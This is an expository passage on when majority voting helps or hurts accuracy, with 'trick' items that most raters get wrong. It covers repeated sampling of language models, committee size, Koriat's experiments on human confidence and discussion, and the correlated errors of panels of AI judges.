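Chen and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: 151 on high-school physics, 817 from TruthfulQA (which tests whether models give truthful answers), 198 from GPQA (written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry) and 500 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. They collected 400 answers to each question, simulated votes by drawing from those answers with replacement, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

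Accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. Chen and colleagues found that 53% of the physics questions were easy items for a simple vote and 47% were trick items. With more votes, accuracy increased on the easy items and decreased on the trick items, as the theory predicts. The share of trick items was this large because the model was old, and current models should not be expected to show the same share.

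One AVeriTeC claim was that all American ballots arriving after election day would be thrown out. GPT-3.5 correctly rejected the claim in 34% of its answers but said there was not enough evidence in 56%, so a vote over many calls is almost always wrong. On a claim about renewable energy in Iowa, 67% of the answers were correct, so voting improves accuracy. Over the whole AVeriTeC set, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000.

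With more than a few hundred votes, the simulation mostly shows which answer was most common among the 400 stored ones. When two answers are almost equally likely, the most common stored one may not be the one the model is most likely to give. This could misclassify some close questions, but not one with a gap as wide as 34% to 56%.

They also tried to predict the whole curve from a few points. With more than two options, no exact formula is as simple as the one above, so they fitted an approximate curve in which the error on easy questions and the accuracy on difficult ones both shrink roughly exponentially. On AVeriTeC, they fitted it to the results for 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 calls, and its predictions for 100 randomly chosen numbers of calls closely matched the measured accuracy. The formula for the best number of votes was also right on all fifteen simulated sets they tried, but this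 is weaker evidence because they generated those sets from the two-type model.

They also tested a system in which the model first checks its own answers and votes only on those it judges correct. This filter can turn a trick question into an easy one by removing the tempting wrong answer, or an easy question into a trick one by removing the right answer. The best score was not always higher with the filter than without it, and on TruthfulQA it was lower.

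### The size of committees

The same arithmetic applies to committees that face many decisions. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) asked whether committees, which rarely have more than 40 members, should be larger. Their simulations and mathematical analysis suggested that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate over a realistic mix of tasks. The members can be selected at random from a larger group and need not be the best experts available. The abstract of the full study, published in *Decision* in 2018 and quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), gives elections with surprising outcomes and sudden turns in financial trends as examples of tasks that most experts get wrong.

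The 2015 abstract states two conditions for the result. Accuracy on easy tasks must be further above chance than accuracy on difficult tasks is below it, and easy tasks must be more common. With two options, the first condition is $p_E+p_T>1$, which ensures that accuracy eventually falls as the group grows. But the two conditions together do not ensure that some group is more accurate than a single member. If competence is 0.99 on 60% of tasks and 0.25 on 40%, both conditions hold, yet accuracy is 0.694 for one member and 0.662 for a group of three. Groups can gain almost nothing on the easy tasks, so their losses on the difficult tasks outweigh the gains from the start. The second condition should be that the share of easy tasks exceeds $\alpha_0$.

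This correction does not affect the four real cases that Galesic's lecture slides, *Social learning strategies*, take from published data on experts and on general knowledge. In all four, $\alpha_0$ is below one half, so it is enough for most tasks to be easy. The table uses the competences from the slides and assumes, for comparison, that 70% of the tasks are easy.

| Field | Easy tasks | Difficult tasks | One rater | Best number of raters | Majority accuracy at that number |
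|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election forecasts | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.718 | 5 | 0.756 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.690 | 9 | 0.775 |
| Economic forecasts | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.731 | 7 | 0.798 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.716 | 5 | 0.770 |

In every row, accuracy approaches 0.70 as the group grows, so the best group is between 5.6 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than a very large one. The best group sizes fit the slides' conclusion that a team of five to nine can do as well as a larger one or better. They also fit the range of five to seven members in the Santa Fe Institute's account of the research. However, they depend on the assumed share of easy tasks, and fall to 3, 7, 5 and 5 if that share is 60% instead of 70%.

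Small groups have this advantage because they do not reliably reproduce the opinion of the whole pool. If most raters in the pool are wrong, a large group will almost certainly be wrong too, but a small one may happen to contain a correct majority. In the 70/30 set, five raters get a trick item right 32% of the time, compared with 2% for 101 raters. The drawback is that five raters get about one easy item in 117 wrong.

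The argument does not fully explain why committees are small. Small committees are also cheaper and can hold discussions more easily, and either reason could explain their size regardless of accuracy. But the calculation shows that a committee with a mixed workload may lose little accuracy by staying small.

### When everyone follows the same cue

Trick items can arise even if every source of information is more often right than wrong. In the first model in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014), animals use two cues to choose by majority between two options, such as two feeding sites. Each animal samples the independent cue separately, and it is right with probability $r_L$. The shared cue looks the same to the whole group and is right with probability $r_H$. Each animal follows the independent cue with probability $w$ and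 the shared cue otherwise.

If the shared cue is right, an animal votes correctly with probability $wr_L+(1-w)$, which is above one half. If the shared cue is wrong, only animals that follow a correct independent cue vote correctly, so the probability is $wr_L$. When $wr_L$ is below one half, every item on which the shared cue is wrong is a trick item, and majority accuracy approaches $r_H$, the probability that the shared cue is right, as the group grows.

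The shared cue can decide the outcome even when few animals follow it. Suppose three quarters of the animals use an independent cue that is right 55% of the time, and one quarter use a shared cue that is right half the time. Competence is 0.6625 when the shared cue is right and 0.4125 when it is wrong. One animal is right with probability 0.538, and a group of 15 is right with probability 0.575, the highest for any group size. A very large group is right only half the time, because the minority that follows the shared cue decides every vote.

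Their second model has a single cue whose quality varies for the whole group at once, such as a smell in water that currents make easier or harder to trace. With probability $g$, conditions are good and each animal is right with probability $r+\epsilon$. Otherwise, each is right with probability $r-\epsilon$. The accuracy of a very large group approaches 1 if $r-\epsilon$ is above one half, and $g$ if it is below. The 70/30 set fits this model with $r=0.65$, $\epsilon=0.25$ and $g=0.7$.

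Larger groups always did better in only a third of the possible combinations of $r$ and $\epsilon$. In most of the others, the best group size was one. Moderate groups were best in only a small share of combinations, whereas Galesic and colleagues found them best in many cases. The two results are compatible because Kao and Couzin gave equal weight to every combination, including many with a large $\epsilon$, where conditions make the cue either almost perfect or strongly misleading. In the fields that Galesic lists, competence on difficult tasks is between 0.34 and 0.43, so adding a few raters lowers accuracy only slightly on those tasks. Neither approach measures how often such mixtures occur in nature or in committee work.

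### What the average leaves open

An overall accuracy score says little about where majority accuracy is heading. Let average competence be $\mu$ and limit accuracy be $L$, and suppose for simplicity that no item has competence of exactly one half. On the share $L$ of items that a very large majority gets right, competence can be at most 1. On the remaining share $1-L$, it must be below one half. Unless every item is easy, therefore,

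$$\mu<L+\tfrac12(1-L),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L>2\mu-1.$$

A set of items can come arbitrarily close to this bound if competence is 1 on some items and just below one half on the rest. If every item instead has competence $\mu$, and $\mu$ is above one half, limit accuracy is 1. An average competence of 0.75 is therefore compatible with any limit accuracy from just above 0.50 up to 1.

The lower bound equals $\mu-(1-\mu)$ and the upper bound equals $\mu+(1-\mu)$, so unlimited voting can raise or lower accuracy by no more than the error rate of a single rater. The limit accuracy must be above 0.90 when the average is 0.95, but it could be almost as low as 0.10 when the average is 0.55.

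When $\mu$ is below one half, a similar argument gives an upper bound. Competence exceeds one half on the share $L$ of easy items and is at least 0 elsewhere, so $L<2\mu$ whenever there are any easy items. The limit accuracy can be anything from 0 to almost $2\mu$.

These ranges overlap so much that a pool with a lower average can have a much more accurate majority. For example, a pool with competence of 0.99 on 12% of items and 0.49 on the other 88% has an average of 0.55 and a limit accuracy of 0.12. A pool with competence of 0.51 on 88% of items and 0.01 on the other 12% has an average of only 0.45 but a limit accuracy of 0.88.

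Average accuracy constrains majority accuracy more tightly in small groups. Liu derives the exact range of majority accuracy for three votes, which runs from 0.719 to 0.844 when the average is 0.75. The lower end never exceeds the average, so average accuracy alone cannot guarantee that three votes will beat one.

### What the correlation between raters adds

The average ignores how much competence varies between items. A natural remedy is to measure how often two raters are right or wrong together. Suppose that they are equally competent on each item and answer independently once the item is fixed. The covariance of their correctness over the set is then the variance of competence across items, as shown earlier. Each rater's correctness is a yes-or-no variable with mean $\mu$, so its own variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

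$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

In the 70/30 set, the mean of $p^2$ is $0.7\times0.81+0.3\times0.16=0.615$. The variance of $p$ is $0.615-0.75^2=0.0525$, and the correlation is $0.0525/0.1875=0.28$. If the two raters had different strengths, the covariance of their competences would replace the variance in the numerator.

The correlation still does not determine how accurate the majority of a large group will be. A set with competence 0.979 on half the items and 0.521 on the other half has the same average as the 70/30 set, 0.75. Each item is 0.229 from the average, so the variance is about 0.0525 and the correlation is again 0.28. But this set has no trick items, so its limit accuracy is 1.

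| Number of raters | 0.9 on 70%, 0.4 on 30% | 0.979 on 50%, 0.521 on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| 11 | 0.774 | 0.778 |
| 101 | 0.706 | 0.832 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 1 |

With up to nine raters, the majority vote is more accurate on the set that contains trick items. From eleven raters onwards, it is more accurate on the other set, and the gap eventually reaches 30 percentage points. A trial with a few raters per item could therefore favour the set on which the majority vote of a large group is much less accurate.

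The correlation measures how widely competence is spread, but not how much of the spread lies below one half. Liu works out exactly how much an average and a correlation reveal when taken together. The largest possible share of trick items comes from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. For the values here, the share can approach but not reach

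$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p)+(\mu-\tfrac12)^2}=\frac{0.0525}{0.0525+0.0625}\approx0.46.$$

Limit accuracy can therefore be anything from about 0.54 to 1. Measuring the correlation raises the lower bound only from 0.50 to 0.54. One set of items that nearly reaches this lower bound has competence of 0.96 on 54% of the items and just below one half on the rest.

The correlation is much more useful for a decision about three votes. Given an average above one half, Liu proves that three votes are certain to beat one exactly when $\rho<1-\tfrac{1}{2\mu}$. An equivalent test is that two raters must disagree on more than twice as many items as they both get wrong. In the 70/30 set, they disagree on 27% of items and are both wrong on 11.5%, so the test succeeds, and majority accuracy with three raters must lie between 0.761 and 0.836. (In Liu's tests on small open AI models,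 two answers per question were enough to establish a gain from three votes in two settings.)

Predicting a large group's verdicts requires knowing whether rater competence on each item is above or below one half. Even if the correct answer is known, it takes about 2,300 independent answers to one item to distinguish a competence of 0.521 from one half by two standard errors. Items with competence far from one half need far fewer.

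## Experiments with people on questions most of them get wrong

Voters usually cannot tell whether item-level competence is above or below one half, but a psychologist who knows the correct answers can estimate it by asking a few dozen people the same questions and counting how many get each one right. Asher Koriat of the University of Haifa has been doing this since the 1970s. He calls an item *consensually correct* if most participants choose the right answer and *consensually wrong* if most choose the wrong one. When an item has two options, these categories correspond to easy items and trick items, though a small sample may misclassify some.

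The distinction came from a puzzling result in a 1975 experiment by Koriat, who asked people to match pairs of foreign words with English opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They did not know the languages, but they were right 58% of the time, and more often when they felt surer. It was unclear how anyone could sense which guesses about an unknown language were correct. The next year, Koriat added many word pairs that mislead most people. On those pairs, participants felt surer of their wrong guesses than of their right ones. They were more confident when they chose the popular answer, which had usually been correct in the first experiment.

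### Confidence on easy and trick items

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, repeated the test with general-knowledge questions. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-choice questions and rated the chance that each answer was right, from 50% to 100%. To include enough questions that would fool most people, Koriat collected misleading ones from earlier research and ran pretests. A question counted as easy or trick only if at least 28 of the 41 students gave the same answer, a split that guessing would rarely produce. Answers to the other 57 questions were too evenly split to classify them.

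| | 35 easy items | 57 unclassified items | 13 trick items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 81% | 53% | 23% |
| Mean confidence | 78% | 65% | 69% |
| Confidence of those who were right | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| Confidence of those who were wrong | 67% | 64% | 71% |

(The 2008 text swaps accuracy and confidence for the easy items. Koriat's later work confirms the order used here.)

Accuracy was 58 points lower on the trick items than on the easy ones, but confidence was only nine points lower. Students who got a trick item right were less confident than those who got it wrong. The better-informed half of the class showed the same pattern as the other half, so ignorance does not fully explain it.

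The easy items in that study had larger majorities than the trick items, which may account for the nine-point difference in confidence. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) removed most of this imbalance by comparing 62 easy items with 62 trick items that had majorities of about the same size. The items came from five tasks, including general knowledge, geography and comparing line lengths. The 120 participants were right 68.6% of the time on the easy items and 31.0% of the time on the trick items. Their mean confidence was 70.0% on the easy items and 69.8% on the trick items, so the two sets could not be told apart by average confidence alone.

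### Choosing the more confident of two people

Groups often follow their most confident member. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) examined what would happen if they always did. Participants worked alone, and Koriat then matched people of similar accuracy into virtual pairs. For each item, the pair's answer was the one its more confident member had given. Before comparing confidence ratings, Koriat rescaled them so that everyone had the same average, which stopped habitually confident people from dominating.

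Two sets contained randomly selected items. In one, 38 participants decided which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd pattern. In the other, 60 participants compared the areas and populations of randomly paired European countries. The remaining three sets deliberately included trick items. In these, 38 people compared irregular lines, 40 compared the areas of shapes, and 40 of the 41 students from 2008 answered the general-knowledge questions.

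| Task | Items | Average member right | More confident member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd pattern, random items | 256 | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Country areas, random pairs | 90 | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| Country populations, random pairs | 90 | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Lines, easy | 32 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Lines, trick | 8 | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Shapes, easy | 24 | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Shapes, trick | 16 | 26.1% | 22.5% |
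| General knowledge, easy | 35 | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| General knowledge, trick | 13 | 22.9% | 19.2% |

The more confident member was more accurate than the average member on every random or easy set, and less accurate on every trick set. For lines and shapes combined, the more confident member did significantly worse on trick items than even the weaker member. The drop on the general-knowledge trick items was small enough to be due to chance. Koriat also tried virtual groups of three on the random sets, and using the most confident member's answer raised accuracy by a further one to two points.

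Since a pair that settles disagreements by tossing a coin is only as accurate as one person, the differences between the last two columns come entirely from the use of confidence. Suppose that both members have competence $p$ on an item and answer independently. They are both right with probability $p^2$ and disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the more confident member is right in a share $c$ of the disagreements, the pair is right with probability

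$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,c \;=\; p+2p(1-p)\left(c-\tfrac12\right).$$

Confidence helps if $c$ is above one half and hurts if it is below. In the lines and shapes tasks, Koriat compared the confidence of people who got an item right with that of people who got it wrong. On 40 of the 50 easy items that at least one person got wrong, those who were right were more confident on average. On 21 of the 24 trick items, those who were wrong were more confident. So $c$ tends to be above one half on easy items and below it on trick items.

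Over all 40 shape comparisons, the loss on the trick items nearly cancels the gain on the easy items, leaving a net gain of 0.2 points. An experimenter who looked only at the overall score would conclude that confidence made almost no difference.

Koriat also had 50 people do the lines and shapes tasks twice, a week apart, and took each person's more confident answer. This raised accuracy on easy items from 81.2% to 82.5%. Accuracy on trick items fell from 25.0% to 24.1%, a change that could be chance. The effects were smaller than when the two answers came from different people, because a person's second answer was usually the same as the first.

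### Where the confidence comes from

One of Koriat's later experiments included the statement "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". Lima is about three degrees of longitude east of Miami, but most people accept statements of this type. Almost everything that comes readily to mind favours the wrong answer. Lima is on the Pacific coast and Miami is near the Atlantic, and people tend to picture South America directly below North America, when most of it is farther east.

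According to Koriat, people who share a culture and an education also share a pool of considerations about such a question. Each person draws a few of them, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and feels more confident the more those considerations agree. Someone who thinks only of reasons to place Lima west of Miami will feel sure that it is west. Someone who also remembers seeing on a globe how far east South America lies may answer correctly, but with less confidence. Confidence therefore depends on how strongly the pool favours one answer, and it is a guide to accuracy only when that answer is correct.

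A small invented model shows how this produces the results for pairs. Suppose that 60% of the considerations in the pool favour the right answer. Each person draws three at random and follows the majority, with full confidence if all three agree and less if they split two to one. A person is then right with probability 0.648. All three considerations agree for one third of the people who are right and 18% of those who are wrong, so when two people disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be right. If the pair adopts that person's answer, and tosses a coin when they are equally confident, it is right with probability 0.683.

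If only 40% of the pool favours the right answer, the same steps give 0.352 for one person and 0.317 for the pair. In both cases, following the more confident member gives the same result as a majority vote of all six considerations. This is Condorcet's theorem with considerations as the voters, and it fails in the same way when their probability of favouring the truth is below one half.

Koriat's evidence that people draw considerations from a pool is indirect. In the 2008 study, Koriat asked all the questions a second time. Students who had first given the majority's answer repeated it 86% of the time, and those who had given the minority's answer repeated it 77% of the time. Their first-round confidence averaged 72.5% in answers they later repeated and 56.4% in answers they changed. Students also reached the majority's answer faster than the minority's, whether or not the majority was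 correct. These results are what one would expect if the students in the minority had drawn a less typical and more divided set of considerations. But Koriat notes that two rival theories also predict greater confidence in popular answers, so the experiments support the link between confidence and popularity more firmly than any one explanation of it.

Confidence also depends on more than an answer's popularity. When Koriat compared 13 easy and 13 trick items with similar majorities, confidence in the popular answer exceeded confidence in the unpopular one by 15.8 points on the easy items but only 4.8 on the trick items. If popularity alone determined confidence, the two gaps should have been about equal. A likely reason for the difference is that some people know the right answer. Someone who has looked up Lima's longitude has good reason to be sure of an unpopular answer. These experiments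 had too few such people to make average confidence higher for the right answer than for the wrong one on trick items.

### When the two people talk

Real pairs can exchange reasons as well as levels of confidence, and a good argument might win support for a minority view. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015) reports two experiments that tested this, each with 80 students in 40 pairs. The first used eight easy and eight trick comparisons of irregular lines. The second used true-or-false geography statements, including the one about Lima, and the analysis covered 14 easy and seven trick items. In both, the students answered alone and then discussed each item until they agreed.

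| Mean of the two experiments | Alone | More confident member | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 80.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Trick items | 33.8% | 30.8% | 24.6% |

Discussion changed accuracy in the same direction as confidence did, but by more. When two students disagreed, the pair adopted the more confident one's answer only 58% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, so something else must have contributed. Koriat suggests it was the arguments the students gave each other. On trick items, people can usually find more arguments for the wrong answer, and those arguments can be convincing.

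Discussion also made the students more confident in their wrong answers. When a pair agreed on a wrong answer to a trick item, the members' average confidence rose from 72% to 80% in the lines experiment and from 80% to 84% in the geography experiment. The effect on accuracy partly persisted after the discussion. When the geography students answered alone again, they got 26% of the trick items right, down from 34% before they had talked.

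Discussion had no significant effect on overall accuracy in either experiment. Accuracy went from 57.7% to 57.2% with the lines and from 64.4% to 66.2% with the geography statements. However, it rose on the items most people got right and fell on the items most people got wrong. Chance variation in the classification of items would not explain this. In the geography experiment, Koriat had set aside two supposed trick items that most students got right when answering alone. Selecting items on their first results tends to make them look more extreme than they are, so later results should move back towards 50%, but both groups of items moved further away from it.

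These results apply to questions that participants could not settle decisively on the spot. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues (2014) with reasoning problems whose answers people can prove to one another. Groups tended to adopt the right answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than the others. Discussion can therefore correct a group's answer to a trick item if someone has the proof and the others can follow it.

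### Can people tell which items are tricky?

If people could recognise trick items in advance, they could reverse their answers or decline to vote. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, warned participants that most people get some items wrong and asked them to point out which ones. In the first experiment, 20 students looked again at the lines and shapes, and called 51% of the easy items and 53% of the trick items deceptive. In the second, Koriat used equal numbers of the two types and told students that exactly half the items were deceptive. They called 49% of the easy items and 51% of the trick items deceptive.

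In a third experiment with 40 geography questions, 50 students flagged 47% of the easy questions and 46% of the trick questions as deceptive. Koriat then gave the same questions to 23 new students, but told them the correct answer to each question before asking whether the question was deceptive. Among the questions with the clearest majorities, these students flagged 35% of the easy ones and 64% of the trick ones. They could apparently judge how misleading a question was by whether the answer surprised them, but this requires knowing the answer.

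The students were much better at predicting what other people would say. In the first experiment, they correctly predicted the popular answer about 80% of the time on both types of item, without being able to tell whether it was true. (A later section covers a voting method that makes use of such predictions.)

People were better at recognising deceptive questions when these were reasoning problems with a quick but wrong answer. In one of Koriat's examples, a frog in a well 30 metres deep jumps up two metres each day and slides back one each night. Many people answer that it needs 30 days to get out, but it escapes on the 29th, when it jumps from 28 metres to the top. Twenty-two students flagged 45% of ten such problems as deceptive, compared with 20% of ten ordinary calculations. Koriat explains that a second, slower way of thinking can show people that their quick answer to the frog problem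 is wrong, whereas they reach the wrong answer about Lima by the same route that usually gives them right answers about geography.

This partial success has limited use. More than half of the trick items went unflagged. At these rates of correct and false flags, a flagged item is more likely to be a trick item than an easy one only if trick items make up more than about 31% of the set. If they make up 10%, four out of five flags would be false alarms.

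### How often the majority is wrong

Koriat's experiments are good evidence of what happens on trick items, but they were not designed to measure how common such items are. The table gives the share of items that most participants got wrong in some of the sets. In the last three sets in the table, participants predicted what most other people would prefer or believe, and the correct answer was the one most people had chosen.

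| Set | Majority wrong | Deliberate inclusion of trick items |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 13 of 105 (12%), with 57 too close to classify | Yes |
| Line lengths | 8 of 40 (20%) | Yes |
| Shape areas | 16 of 40 (40%) | Yes |
| Directions between cities | 17 of 40 (43%) | Yes |
| Other people's word associations | 36 of 60 (60%) | Yes |
| Other people's preferences | 10 of 60 (17%) | No |
| Other people's social beliefs | 4 of 60 (7%) | No |
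| Other people's social attitudes | 4 of 50 (8%) | No |

In the first five sets, the share of items with wrong majorities mostly reflects how hard Koriat looked for trick items. The other three sets together had wrong majorities on 18 of 170 items, or about 11%. Some of those were probably close splits that a different group of 40 students might have reversed.

Two other sources give similar figures. In Miller's university tests, the most popular answer was wrong on about 13% of questions. Koriat's evidence, from random pairs of European countries, is less direct. The people who were wrong were more confident than those who were right on 9 of the 90 area questions and 8 of the 90 population questions. If that reversal is a rough sign of a trick item, about one in ten of these questions were trick items. The sign is rough because a few unusually confident people can produce the reversal by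 chance when nearly everyone else is right.

A much larger study gives strong evidence about crowds but not about this share. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, such as flags, dog breeds and the populations of countries. Student volunteers found a source of questions for each area and picked 20 at random. The researchers then reviewed and pilot-tested the questions, partly to avoid ones that everyone or no one was likely to answer well. They used the most popular answer to each multiple-choice question and the median answer to each numerical one as the crowd's answer.

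On average, the crowd's answer to a single question was better than about 65% of individuals' answers. Over the 20 questions in a subject area, the crowd outperformed about 85% of individuals. The second figure is higher because even the best individuals did badly on some questions, while the crowd was more consistent. These percentiles compare the crowd with its members and do not show whether its answers were correct. On a multiple-choice question, all wrong answers are equally wrong, so the crowd's rank also depends on how ties are counted. Simoiu and colleagues also found that the crowd did worse when participants could see its current answer before giving their own.

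### Which questions get into the sample

Psychologists studying overconfidence had already argued about how questions are selected. Many experiments had found that people's confidence in their general knowledge exceeded their accuracy. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) attributed this largely to the choice of questions. On their theory, people answer by using cues that are usually valid. For example, when asked which of two cities is larger, they may pick the one with a famous football team. Test writers tend to choose exceptions, such as a small city with a great team, and these questions make people who rely on a good cue look both ignorant and overconfident.

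The experiments supported them. According to Koriat, participants in the 1991 study were right on 52.9% of informally selected questions in one experiment and 56.2% in another. On questions drawn at random from a defined class, they were right 71.7% and 75.3% of the time, and the overconfidence disappeared. In 1994, the psychologist Peter Juslin asked people to choose questions that would make a good test of knowledge. Accuracy was 62.8% on the questions they chose and 76.2% on randomly selected ones.

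Selection of this kind could greatly inflate the share of trick items. Suppose 10 questions in a pool of 100 are tricky. If a test writer finds nine of them interesting enough to keep, but only 27 of the 90 easy ones, trick items make up a quarter of the finished test. Koriat's experiment with the revealed answers suggests that test writers can select this way because they know the answers and can see which ones are surprising. However, the lower accuracy in the studies by Gigerenzer and Juslin does not prove that their informal sets contained more trick items, because an average of 52.9% could also come from questions on which nearly everyone was guessing.

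Koriat accepts that only random sampling of questions can show how well people do in ordinary life, but objects to generalizing about human judgment from random samples alone. Such samples contain so few trick items that confidence appears to track the correct answer. Researchers have to add trick items deliberately to see that it tracks the popular answer. They can therefore use deliberate selection to study how confidence and discussion affect answers to trick items, and random selection to estimate how common those items are.

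Even a random sample gives an estimate only for the class of questions it was drawn from. Pairs of European countries form a clearly defined class, but people rarely need a vote to compare their populations. Groups more often vote on questions put to them because the answer is in doubt. None of these experiments sampled such questions, so the share of trick items among those questions could be higher or lower than one in ten.

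## Experiments with AI judges and repeated votes

People who answer the same question twice usually give the same answer, so psychologists estimate item-level competence by asking many people. An AI model can answer a question hundreds of times without access to its earlier answers, and the share of correct answers estimates that model's own competence on the item.

When several models vote once each, instead of one model voting repeatedly, item-level competence is the share of the model population that gets the item right. Suppose six models in ten always answer a question correctly and the other four always get it wrong. A panel drawn at random from these models has a competence of 0.6, so enlarging it helps. Asking one of the four repeatedly gives a competence of 0, and more votes don't help. Repetition averages out the randomness in one model's answers and a panel averages out the peculiarities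 of individual models, but neither corrects a mistake that most of the models make.

Average scores are as misleading for AI models as for people. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent advisers who are each right with probability 0.51 on half the items and 0.89 on the other half. Their average competence is 0.70, but the majority is right on only about 76% of the items, compared with 94% if competence were 0.70 on every item. They also calculate that a panel of 20 has at least two votes on each side about 61% of the time, whether competence is 0.9 or 0.1.

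### One judge asked nine times

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 yes-or-no checks. In each check, an AI judge reads another AI system's work and decides whether it meets one stated requirement. Of these checks, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern agentic coding, where the judge reads the full record of an AI system working on a software project. Two groups of people independently labelled every check and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

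In the voting experiment, six judges each voted nine times on every check in a fixed subset containing a fifth of the checks. The table shows how many percentage points the agentic coding score changed compared with a single vote.

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
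| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

Five of the six judges improved with repeated votes, mostly within the first three to five. On the research reports, all six improved with nine votes, but by less than one point each. GPT-OSS-120B's coding score rose slightly and then fell. The theory predicts this pattern for some mixtures of easy and trick items, and Chen and colleagues had found it with GPT-3.5.

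Peng and colleagues explain the fall by grouping GPT-OSS-120B's coding checks by how many of its nine answers to each check were right. Fewer than half were right on 19.8% of the checks. Accuracy on this group fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine.

The decline within this group is weak evidence, because the same nine answers determine both the group and the vote. If at most four of the nine answers to a check are right, the nine-vote majority must be wrong, so the final zero is guaranteed. A judge that tossed a coin would also produce such a group, but about 36% of its answers within the group would be right, compared with only 10.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Most of these checks must therefore have been real trick items for GPT-OSS-120B.

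The fall in the overall score does not depend on the grouping, so it is better evidence that extra votes did harm. Its size is less certain, because a few checks could account for all of it. In plain accuracy, the trick checks could lower the score by at most 10.5% of 19.8%, or about 2.1 points. The score fell by more because it is a balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, and then to each of four categories. Only 17% of the coding checks in the full benchmark are unmet requirements. If the subset of about 169 checks has the same mix, the planning category contains about three unmet requirements, each worth about four points of the overall score.

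The five judges that gained from voting probably had many trick items too. They scored between 74 and 84 with a single vote on the full set of coding checks, and voting added at most 4.5 points on the subset. They therefore seem to repeat most of their errors from vote to vote.

A different judge might get those checks right. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16% on the research reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 was the strictest on coding and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. With overlaps this small, a mixed panel could correct some of its members' errors, although the overlaps are probably still larger than independent errors would produce.

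### Nine models asked once

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people.

The panel scored 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of the best judge, Qwen3-32B. On three further sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. This comparison favors the best judge, because identifying it requires an answer key. The panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points on the first set.

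All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If they had made their errors independently, they would all have been wrong on less than one item. Kohli summarises the shared errors as a number of *effective votes*, using a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here $\bar\rho$ is 0.391, so nine judges provide $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.18$ effective votes. However many judges join, the number cannot exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, if the correlation stays the same.

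Kohli predicted about 94% for independent judges and attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to some items being harder than others. To estimate the 6.8%, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, measured each judge's error rates within each group, and simulated judges who voted independently at those rates. With ten groups instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall.

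This method relies on human disagreement, which is a poor measure of how hard an item is for the models. Its rank correlation with the models' own disagreement was only 0.30. Within a group, the simulation gives a judge the same error rates on every item with the same correct answer, so it averages trick items with easy ones and then applies the jury theorem to the average.

In a different calculation, the nine judges have the same competence on any given item and answer independently, but their competence varies across items. If it follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, the judges' mean accuracy of 0.675 and the correlation of 0.391 determine the curve.

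| | Kohli's panel | Independent votes, competence varying by item |
|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 29.0% | 28.8% |
| All nine wrong | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Majority right | 72.0% | 70.9% |

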